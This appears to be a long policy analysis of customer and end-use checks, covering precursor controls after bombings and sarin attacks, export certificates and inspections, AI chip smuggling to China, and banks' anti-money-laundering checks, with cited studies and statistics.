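Anders Breivik registered a farming company in Norway, rented a real farm and ordered about six tonnes of fertiliser, which his supplier later described as a fairly standard order. In July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shot dead 69 more on the island of Utøya. The check on business buyers failed because everything he showed the seller fit his cover story. He would probably have passed the EU's present test too, which is whether the intended use fits the customer's trade.

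Norwegian customs officers did flag Breivik, who had bought a small amount of a different chemical from a supplier in Poland. As part of an international project to track precursors, they passed his name to the security service along with a few dozen others. The service left the list largely untouched for months. Norway's official inquiry concluded that better working methods could have brought him to the service's attention before the attack. It did not conclude that the service could and should have stopped him, since a small lawful purchase by a man with a farm would not have justified much intrusion.

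The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands. The cult had money and trained chemists, and it bought its ingredients by the tonne through front companies that sellers took for ordinary businesses. Japan did not restrict domestic sales of sarin's precursors as weapons ingredients until after the subway attack, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, designed mainly to end state programmes, took effect only in 1997. Even a modern check on business buyers might have missed the cult, because a chemical company has an obvious reason to buy chemicals. Someone who could see the purchases of all the cult's companies together would have had a better chance of detecting it.

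Purchase records did help the police begin to connect the cult's companies with suspicious orders after the Matsumoto attack. The police also found chemical traces of sarin production near the cult's compound. When a newspaper reported the traces on 1 January 1995, the cult destroyed its stocks. It then made the sarin for the subway attack in a rush, and the impurity of that batch probably saved many lives. The police did not raid the compound until two days after the subway attack.

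### What bomb-makers did when an ingredient became scarce

In 1972 the British government limited the strength of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser on sale in Northern Ireland. The Provisional IRA learned to work with the weaker product and also used other ingredients. Two decades later it was still wrecking parts of city centres with large fertiliser bombs, as in London in 1993 and Manchester in 1996. The restriction made bomb-making more laborious, and may have caused delays and failures that nobody counted. But a group with experienced engineers, secure places to work and many years to adapt could still build large bombs.

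The Afghan government went further in January 2010 and banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser outright, because the Taliban used it in most of their roadside bombs. Factories in Pakistan kept making it legally, and smugglers carried it over the border. Some bomb-makers later switched to another industrial chemical. The US military counted roughly 15,000 roadside bombs, found or detonated, in 2010 and about 16,500 in 2011. The United States had sent 30,000 extra troops in the same period, which gave the Taliban more targets, so the ban may still have prevented some attacks. But the totals suggest that any reduction was too small to outweigh the growth of the war.

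Both groups had territory or safe houses, supporters who could buy or smuggle for them, and time to experiment. A lone attacker in Europe has less of each, so the same restriction may work better there. But a lone attacker can also give up on explosives. The Commission's 2026 agenda notes that terrorists have turned to cheap, simple methods such as knives and vehicles. These can be as deadly as bombs. A man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016 killed 86 people, while the Manchester Arena bomber killed 22 in May 2017.

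### Why attack counts settle so little

Deaths from explosives attacks in the EU rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the first EU law's restrictions began to apply in September 2014. The Commission's assessment cites an estimate that such attacks cost €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016. The obvious explanation for the rise in deaths is the campaign by the Islamic State group, whose members carried out the Paris and Brussels attacks. The rise doesn't show that the law failed, because the toll might have been the same or higher without it.

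Even without such an upheaval, the numbers would be too small. Suppose that a country averages four bombings every five years, and that a new rule truly halves the risk. If attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly *k* attacks in a period follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of attacks, which is 4 in the five years before the rule and 2 in the five years after it. Even with this drop, there is a 27% chance that the second period will have at least as many attacks as the first, which would make the rule look useless. If the rule does nothing and λ stays at 4, there is a 24% chance of two or fewer attacks in the second period, which could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

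To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of attacks at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 46 expected attacks in the period before the rule. At four attacks every five years, that period would last 57 years, and they would need another 57 years under the rule. Real attacks are even harder to analyse because they come in clusters. For example, the same network carried out the Paris and Brussels attacks. The Commission's agenda also gives 120 terrorist attacks of all kinds in the EU in 2023 and 58 in 2024, including failed and foiled ones, so a rule introduced between those years would have appeared to halve attacks even if it had no effect.

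The drug studies could compare American states that adopted pharmacy rules at different times, because police were finding hundreds of laboratories. European countries also chose different rules for bomb ingredients, but bombings are too rare for the same comparison, and a buyer can cross an open border or order online. Measuring earlier steps would be more practical, such as how often shops refuse undercover test buyers or which ingredients police find in foiled plots.

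The Commission had some promising evidence. Companies withdrew products containing restricted chemicals, consumers in some licensing countries had trouble finding those products, and some countries reported a significant fall in police cases involving precursors. But this evidence came from national authorities judging their own systems, with no comparison group. The Commission's assessment also found that terrorists were still getting regulated chemicals without stealing them, by buying them in ordinary shops, ordering them online, or falsely claiming to be professionals.

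The National Academies' 2018 review, which drew on the European experience, could not settle the question either. It called for a more rigorous analysis before any new American rule and asked federal agencies to collect better data on which chemicals bombers use. It also recommended research on how hard a chemical must be to obtain before a terrorist switches to another, and whether the substitute would be more or less dangerous.

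### What farmers, shops and hobbyists paid

The American fertiliser rule has the clearest official estimate of costs, although nobody has had to pay them. In 2011 DHS expected the rule to cover between 64,950 and 106,200 buyers, including farms, golf courses, landscapers and mines, and between 2,486 and 6,236 sellers. It estimated that the rule would cost $300 million to $1.04 billion over ten years, with a central estimate of about $671 million, or $96 million a year. DHS could not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent, but if one attack did $1 billion of harm, the rule would have to prevent about one every ten years to be worth the money. In 2018 the National Academies noted that the United States had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s. After that, a vehicle bomb wrecked part of downtown Nashville in December 2020, and a car bomb made with ammonium nitrate hit a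 fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025. Large attacks are still rare enough that preventing one every ten years is a demanding standard, though a single attack that did far more than $1 billion of harm would change the calculation.

In Europe, much of the burden came from inconsistent rules. A company selling across the EU had to learn each country's mix of bans, licences and registers. Shops that dealt mostly with the public struggled to tell who counted as a professional, because the old law did not define the term clearly. Sellers outside the EU had no duty to check, which gave them an advantage over those that obeyed the rules. Small shops were the hardest to reach with guidance. Research in one country found that many retailers did not know they were selling precursors.

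Hobbyists' losses depended on where they lived. In the 12 countries with a complete ban, they could not apply for a licence. Elsewhere, some authorities granted licences by default, while others required a special reason. The 2019 law set common criteria but also tightened some limits. Without a licence, model aircraft enthusiasts were now allowed nitromethane fuel of up to 16% strength, down from 30%. As with cold medicine, official counts miss people who gave up or switched to a weaker product, though some who switched lost very little because the weaker product worked just as well.

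### Do alert sellers do more than identity checks?

People who favour relying on sellers' suspicions often cite Aldawsari's arrest as their main example. The Commission adds a German case from 2015, in which a shop reported a suspicious purchase and police arrested a couple before a cycling race in Frankfurt. The buyer had given a false name, so the staff's suspicion was more useful than the identity check. The Commission describes this as a thwarted terrorist attack. A German court later convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences, but did not find it proved that he had planned to attack the race.

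Large-scale identity screening has found few suspects. Under CFATS, the government checked about 500,000 people who had or wanted access to high-risk sites and found 13 on the terrorist watchlist, or one in about 38,000. The vetting cost the government roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack on a chemical plant, but being on the watchlist does not prove that. The screening may also have deterred others from applying for access. DHS has rejected the GAO's recommendation that it offer voluntary vetting now that the compulsory programme has ended.

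Comparing sellers' reports with identity checks is unfair to the checks because it misses deterrence. A report that leads to an arrest becomes a famous case, but no one records a would-be bomber who leaves the shop when asked for identification. The evidence supports the narrower claim that sellers' reports do more than registration alone, because a shop that writes down a name and sells anyway gives the police nothing to act on before an attack.

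Reports also depend on identity and purpose checks, because a customer's answers can give the seller grounds for suspicion and help investigators. Aldawsari aroused suspicion partly because his supplier expected customers to have an institution and a purpose, and his answers did not fit. The police could then find him because he had given real contact details. Reports also need follow-up, which did not happen before Breivik's attacks.

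The National Academies favoured more support for voluntary reporting, and some American trade groups said that their security programmes included over 90% of businesses in their industry. The United States has since expanded this approach through Operation Flashpoint, a campaign that, according to HSToday, trains shops to recognise and report suspicious buyers. The policy costs little and barely affects honest customers. But the Academies' evidence for it was largely anecdotal, and the Commission found that reporting varied greatly between EU countries. Suspicious buyers are also easier to spot in person. An online shop cannot see that a customer is nervous, and unless it asks what the chemical is for, it may have only the size of the order to judge by.

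## Do end-use certificates keep exports from being diverted?

On their own, end-use certificates have done little to prevent diversion. In the 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons by telling sellers that it was making pesticides. More recently, smugglers have used false paperwork to send AI chips to China. Exporters depend on signed statements more than shops do, because their customers may be beyond the reach of police and courts in the seller's country. The statements are more effective when someone visits the buyer afterwards or a prosecutor can punish a lie.

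### One export, from application to inspection

A Texas company that wants to sell 20 tonnes of a listed precursor to a textile maker in Thailand would ask the buyer for an end-use certificate. In *End-User Certificates*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Bromley and Griffiths (2010) compared three sets of international guidelines on what these certificates should contain when governments buy arms. Under all three, a certificate should give the names and addresses of the exporter and the end user, the country of final destination, the goods and their quantity or value, the intended use, and a dated signature with the signer's name and position. Stricter certificates also forbid re-export, name every middleman and require the buyer to admit inspectors.

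The company then applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses. Officials screen the parties against government lists and consult other departments. If they doubt the buyer, they can send someone to visit before they decide, but they decide nearly all applications without a visit. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* lists 54 such visits in fiscal year 2025 and about 30,500 licence applications processed in calendar year 2025.

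After the chemical arrives, the bureau may check what happened to it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst searches shipping records for risky deliveries, picks one and asks the exporter for the invoice and shipping papers. An officer based abroad arranges a site visit through the embassy and the host government, then looks for the goods and for signs that the buyer is using them as promised.

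The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer has kept to the terms, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or another breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or could not be found. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the analyst should put the buyer on an internal watch list. An unfavourable rating should also start an investigation.

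Chemicals are harder to check than machines. An inspector can count servers or compare serial numbers, but an honest textile maker may have used most of its 20 tonnes of a chemical before anyone arrives. The inspector must then judge from the factory's stock records and output whether normal production explains the missing amount.

### Three schedules, one club and a catch-all

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how useful they are to weapon-makers and how much industry needs them.

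| Schedule | What it covers | Main rule on exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few precursors with almost no peaceful use | Only to other members, in small amounts, for research, medicine or protection, with 30 days' notice |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest amounts, for example in inks | Only to other members, apart from weak mixtures |
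| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, for example in plastics | To non-members only with an end-use certificate from the buyer's government |

The treaty now has 193 members, so the certificate rule for Schedule 3 covers trade with just four countries: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. For trade between members, the treaty relies mainly on industry declarations and international factory inspections, and leaves export licences to national law.

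The Australia Group fills part of this gap. It is an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union whose members agree to require licences for the same goods. Its lists cover more than 80 precursors, along with chemical plant equipment and dangerous pathogens. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they consult it before approving an essentially identical one. This is meant to keep a refused buyer from getting the goods from another member, but it can't keep the buyer from going to countries outside the club, which include China and Russia.

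Because no list can include every useful item, governments added catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods when the exporter knows that they will contribute to a weapon of mass destruction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the American version counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and treats an exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts as having known them. A seller who notices warning signs must resolve them before shipping. The government can also inform a company that a particular sale could serve a forbidden use, and the company then needs a licence.

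Under this rule, a certificate can protect an honest seller by showing that it asked how the goods would be used, but it doesn't protect a seller that accepted an absurd answer. If the buyer lies convincingly and there are no warning signs, the goods are still exported even though the seller has done nothing wrong.

### Iraq's pesticides and Belgium's solvent

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq bought precursors and factory equipment from companies in West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere. Its main purchasing body used the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The pesticide explanation was plausible because Iraq had farms and some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. Few of the precursors were on any export control list at first, so sellers often broke no law by accepting this explanation. A buyer could accurately document the goods,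 quantity and country while misstating only the purpose.

In March 1984 investigators sent by the United Nations confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Several governments began to require export licences, but for different chemicals, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together in Brussels to align their rules. This was the first meeting of what became the Australia Group.

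Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, still supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor in the 1980s. In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of people. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005. In 2007 appeal judges found that he had known what the chemical was for and raised his sentence from 15 to 17 years. Iraq, which had oil revenue, meanwhile worked to make more of its precursors at home, an option small groups usually don't have.

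Exports to Syria again raised the problem that a buyer can give a plausible but false answer about end use. In 2013 the German government disclosed that it had licensed more than 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals for Syria between 2002 and 2006, after judging the declared civilian uses credible. It said it had no sign that Syria had misused them. In January 2012, ten months into Syria's uprising, Britain approved two chemical exports to a buyer that said it finished metal for windows and showers. Britain revoked the licences that summer, before anything shipped.

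The Belgian case was a simpler failure, in which companies exported isopropanol to Syria without a licence. The chemical is a common solvent and disinfectant, and also an ingredient of sarin. Neither the convention nor the Australia Group lists it, but in 2013 the European Union began to require a licence to send the concentrated form to Syria. Belgian companies shipped about 96 tonnes there between 2014 and 2016. They said they had supplied the same trade for years and did not know the rule had changed. In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three companies and two managers, and imposed fines and suspended prison sentences. No public evidence shows that any of this isopropanol went into a weapon.

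Iraq's suppliers would have had to check more than the paperwork to discover the lie. The Belgian shipments were easier to catch, because comparing the product and destination with a published list would have been enough. The shipments even appeared in public trade statistics, yet they continued for more than two years.

### What inspectors find

The certificate itself can also be worthless. Bromley and Griffiths examined one, supposedly from Equatorial Guinea's security ministry, that did not name the exporter, so a dealer could have presented it to several governments for several purchases. Sweden makes forgery harder by printing its own forms on banknote paper and having the signed copy returned through its embassy, but this is little help against a corrupt signatory. According to the Small Arms Survey (2008), many of the certificates that traffickers use are genuine but come from corrupt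 officials.

Certificates from well-regulated countries can be misleading too. In 2005 a dealer's application to the Bosnian authorities contained a Swiss import certificate for weapons including 30,000 assault rifles. Bromley and Griffiths report that 4,272 of the rifles reached Switzerland and nearly 12,000 went to Iraqi government forces. The broker denied involvement in the Iraqi shipments and said someone else had used the documents. Swiss law required the importer to prove the goods had arrived, but the Swiss authorities learned of the cancelled import only after the deadline had passed.

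Visiting the buyer would catch some of these cases. *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022) describes such visits as a mainly American practice until the past decade. It identifies three obstacles to wider use: the importing state must consent, the visits take staff and money, and governments are unsure that the benefits justify them. *Post-export controls*, by the Belgian research institute GRIP, found that most European countries demanded certificates but few checked them after delivery. Germany was then the only EU member to do so systematically. A state that has agreed to inspections may still not cooperate fully. In February 2025 Jordan refused to show Swiss inspectors certain weapons and there was "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*.

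The United States has the longest record of end-use checks. The Commerce Department completed 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Its annual report does not give an overall share of bad results, but the inspector general's audit covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. About 80% were favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. Because the department was refusing to license these goods for Russia, its analysts looked for shipments that might reach Russia through other countries.

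The State Department's programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern, is smaller and finds problems more often. Of more than 350 cases closed in fiscal year 2025, 27% were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases. In nine, officials could not confirm that the foreign company existed. The unfavourable share was more than 40% in 2019 and over a third in 2024. The fall could mean that buyers are behaving better or that officials are picking different cases.

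None of these percentages estimates how often exports in general are diverted. Officials choose to check the shipments that worry them, which should raise the figures, but any buyer who deceives an inspector lowers them. Adding even a small random sample to the targeted checks would give a much better estimate.

The Commerce inspector general found that analysts had no common method for choosing the risky shipments. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the department's main targeting guide. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, and one looked back a year while another looked back five. Officers check fewer than 1% of exported items. When a check went badly, the response was often slow or missing. Seven of the 38 unfavourable results led to no investigation. Of the 94 unverified buyers, 15 were never added to the watch list, and another was added 706 days after its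 check closed.

Some end-use visits are also made by staff of the International Trade Administration, an agency that promotes American exports, and GAO found that BIS could not be sure they were qualified and impartial. According to another GAO review, the State Department has reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019, but it cannot show that it determined whether most known incidents met the legal test for reporting.

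Even a low rate of checking can matter to someone who ships often. If inspectors chose shipments at random and visited a fraction *p* of them, the chance that a smuggler with *n* shipments received at least one visit would be:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shipment has a 1% chance of prompting an inspection visit, 50 shipments have about a 40% chance of prompting at least one. That visit can also expose earlier deliveries. Low inspection rates are therefore a poor defence against a buyer who needs only one delivery, such as a terrorist, but a better one against a business that must keep shipping. This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the fraud when they visit.

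### AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the chip trade is the largest recent test of export paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing power.

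Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

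The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. The group assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that about a quarter of diversion becomes known, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases account for almost 90% of the allegations in the first method, and in one of them the evidence is mainly that a cloud company's data centres held far fewer chips than it had imported. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year, 169,000 chips, is close, but it uses part of the CNAS method. Smugglers seem to have moved at least tens of thousands of chips a year, and probably several times that.

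The other large case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through firms in Southeast Asia. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff recorded a count of 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors say the staff were looking at dummies and the real servers were already gone. They also say that a broker, Willy Sun, and others altered serial-number labels before a Commerce Department inspection that December. Sun agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third man remains at large, and the company is not a defendant.

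Prosecutors had brought several smaller cases in 2025. In Florida, they alleged that a property company that had never completed a property deal bought chips bound for China. A brief look at the buyer's business should have raised questions. In Los Angeles, the shipping papers appeared valid when the goods left. They named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Californian for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China through third countries with false paperwork, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

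The controls may still have had some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By contrast, when American states restricted cold medicine, the price of methamphetamine barely moved because Mexican supply filled the gap. A large and lasting premium on chips suggests that smugglers have not replaced everything Chinese companies would have bought legally, though some of the premium pays smugglers for their risk. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which the rules generally allowed until November 2026. This is also displacement, but the smuggling estimates exclude it.

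### Delays, lost sales and whole countries

Licensing delays honest exporters. The US Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. A large manufacturer can plan for a two-month wait, but a small one may lose the order to a competitor in a country with looser rules.

Lost sales are easiest to see in chips, and they may continue after a control ends. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for it. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, as Epoch AI notes.

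The US government has since permitted some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, case by case. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could allow sales of up to one million chips. If China bought them all, these legal sales would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. Legal sales reduce the reward for smuggling, but they also give China much of what the control was meant to withhold.

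When officials can't tell which buyers in a country are honest, they sometimes restrict all of them. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. A Malaysian university therefore needs a licence when the local branch of a qualifying American company does not, regardless of either's record. The same rule restricts data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that this will hurt firms that train their models abroad. Nationality limits on access to AI models would similarly restrict honest users along with dishonest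 ones.

Developing countries have complained about export controls on chemicals for decades. Many joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted its inspections, but still faced licence rules set by the Australia Group, to which they did not belong. The group's members reply that they refuse very few applications. That may be true, but a count of refusals leaves out the buyers whom suppliers never bothered to quote.

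### When a signed purpose is worth having

A declaration of purpose gives an inspector something specific to test. A warehouse with no servers in it proves little on its own, but a buyer who has made a declaration has to explain where they went. The inspection must also be hard to stage. Super Micro's staff allegedly counted servers that were props, which a count could not expose. Checking that the machines were running would have been a stronger test.

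The declaration also helps prosecutors, who may find it easier to prove that a customer lied on a form than to prove what happened to the goods abroad. American penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over exports to a restricted company. The threat of punishment probably deters established firms like this one most, because they have assets and reputations to protect.

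A signed certificate is much less of a deterrent to a shell company that will vanish after the sale, or to people whom American courts cannot reach. Selling restricted chips inside China is not a crime there. Enforcement is also slow. The inspector general found that BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in two years and closed seven, and that a case generally takes four to five years. Van Anraat was convicted 17 years after Halabja. A signature is most useful when the signer expects to be found, still has something to lose, and lives in a country that will prosecute or extradite.

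## Does customer checking stop criminals at banks?

Banks' customer checks give investigators useful evidence, but nobody has shown that they reduce the crimes that produce dirty money. They are the largest trial of know-your-customer rules, since nearly every country requires them. They go further than a signed end-use certificate because a bank must find out who controls a corporate customer and keep monitoring the customer after the account opens. The first duty addresses the problem of companies that exist only on paper, which also appeared in the chip-smuggling cases.

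### From the first form to the police

Suppose a woman wants to open an account for a company that imports furniture. The bank asks for her passport and proof of address, and checks her name against sanctions lists. These checks are meant to catch people who use false names or are under sanctions.

The bank then asks who really owns or controls the company. This person, called the beneficial owner, may not be one of the directors or shareholders named in the company's papers. The bank asks this to catch criminals who send someone respectable in their place or hide behind a chain of companies.

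The bank then rates the customer's risk, based on their country and trade, how much cash the business handles and what payments it expects. A high rating should lead to more questions, such as where the money came from, so that staff spend their time on the customers most likely to be laundering money.

Software then monitors the account. If the furniture importer starts receiving cash deposits in several cities and sending the money abroad the same day, the software raises an alert. Monitoring is meant to catch customers who got through the entry checks, including those who were honest at the time.

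If staff cannot explain the payments, they send a suspicious-transaction report to a government financial intelligence unit. In the United States, that unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. An American bank usually has 30 days to report and must not tell the customer. The report gives investigators a lead, but it does not freeze the money or require the bank to close the account.

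### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most have lawful uses, such as holding property, but if nobody records the owner, an investigator who traces money to the company cannot trace it any further. Specialist agents and law firms set up these companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. International standards require that the authorities be able to find the owner, so in practice these agents must ask for identification.

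To test whether agents who set up companies check their customers' identities, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost, and most also asked which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly assigned customer profiles to agents, so any systematic difference in the answers would come from the customer described.

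Of the agents' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Customers had to approach an average of about 25 agents in tax havens to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about eight in the rich countries of the OECD. A later paper from the same project put the OECD figure at about ten. American agents seldom answered, but 41.5% of those who did asked for no documents.

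The tax havens' better record suggests that checks can work when a government licenses agents and inspects their files, which the United States did not do. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and six other places, no agent offered an untraceable company. But a criminal needs only one careless agent anywhere, and outside the main American sample, 8.4% of emails produced an offer without identification. If each email had that chance independently, 20 emails would have an 83% chance of producing at least one such offer.

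The table gives the answers to four kinds of customer in the international sample.

| Customer in the email | No reply | Refused | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Government procurement consultant from a country with high corruption | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Consultant to Muslim charities, from a country associated with terrorism | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
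| Consultant offering extra payment for confidentiality | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

The researchers found it especially worrying that agents asked the corrupt-looking customer for certified documents less often, but most of that drop came from agents who did not reply. Among those who replied, 33% required certified documents from this customer and 34% from the low-risk one. The agents were mostly indifferent to the risk of corruption, which is still a failure because they are supposed to check risky customers more closely.

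Agents were warier of the possible terrorist, but they showed it mainly by not replying. Quoting the international rule to them made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, cut the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11% to under 8%. Agents seem to respond more to an authority that can punish them than to a standard.

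*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a second round from 2020 and 2021. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The share of agents requiring certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so small changes mean little. But many countries had passed new ownership laws between the rounds, which should have produced a visible improvement.

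One likely reason is that the new public registers of owners accepted whatever people typed. Britain's register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities.

### How banks treated doubtful customers

For *Banking Bad?* (2025), Findley, Nielson and Sharman registered 12 real shell companies and sent more than 15,000 emails asking some 5,000 banks for accounts. They varied the country of registration and the revenue each company claimed. Banks responded only slightly to risk, and companies that claimed more revenue did no better.

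According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), banks tended to accept or reject high-risk companies outright instead of checking them more closely. Outright rejection gives honest companies from suspect countries no chance to prove themselves and doesn't stop dishonest ones from trying another bank. About a third of the replies requesting documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

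### How much criminal money do the authorities catch?

The usual measure of success is the share of dirty money that governments seize. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), put the amount available for laundering in 2009 at $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of the world's output. They estimated that governments probably seized or froze around 0.2% of what criminals laundered through the financial system, which would be roughly $3 billion.

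Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), reports that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. It puts businesses' annual compliance spending at more than $300 billion, roughly a hundred times the amount intercepted.

Both percentages are shares of a total that nobody has measured. The UNODC figure combines earlier estimates that used different methods and definitions, and Pietschmann and Walker warn that no method is a gold standard. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* traces the most widely quoted range, 2% to 5% of world output, to a 1998 International Monetary Fund estimate. Pol admits in the paper's abstract that the data are "poorly validated".

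Neither exact percentage is very reliable, but it seems safe to say that governments seize very little of the money criminals launder. Only an enormous error would change that finding. If criminals laundered just a fifth of what the UNODC report estimates, governments would still have seized only 1% of it.

A low seizure rate does not prove that the checks fail, because it does not count the crimes they deter. A burglar alarm that frightened off every burglar would leave no stolen goods to recover. Pol's comparison of spending with confiscated money has the same problem, since the spending is meant to prevent crime, not to make a profit.

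*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) tries to measure the effect on crime more directly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, inspects countries about once a decade on a schedule fixed in advance. Countries make over 85% of their improvements during the three-year assessment period. The researchers could therefore compare countries under assessment with countries that were not, without assuming that countries tighten their rules at random.

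Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31%. Drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over four years. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, though foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Fracassi and colleagues caution that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short to show an effect. Stricter rules could also leave the recorded total unchanged by deterring some crimes while exposing others that would have stayed hidden.

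There is some evidence of deterrence. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which tougher enforcement reduced criminals' bank deposits. But Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering has become harder or more expensive. It should have if the rules deterred launderers on a large scale, just as a real shortage of precursors raised the price of methamphetamine.

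### What investigators do with the reports

Nazzari and Reuter found that the system helps the police. Reports from banks and casinos have supported American cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). The reports give investigators new details or confirm what they already suspected.

American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-transaction reports in fiscal year 2023. Estimates of how useful such reports are differ widely because they measure different things. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, about 72% of investigators and other staff said they had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. But a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that law enforcement followed up with the typical bank on only about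 4% of its suspicious-transaction reports.

The industry figure understates use because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The GAO's figure counts people, so it would be high even if they all used the same few reports. Both figures are consistent with a system that is more useful for investigating known suspects than for identifying new ones. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can find years of records, but most reports probably don't start an investigation.

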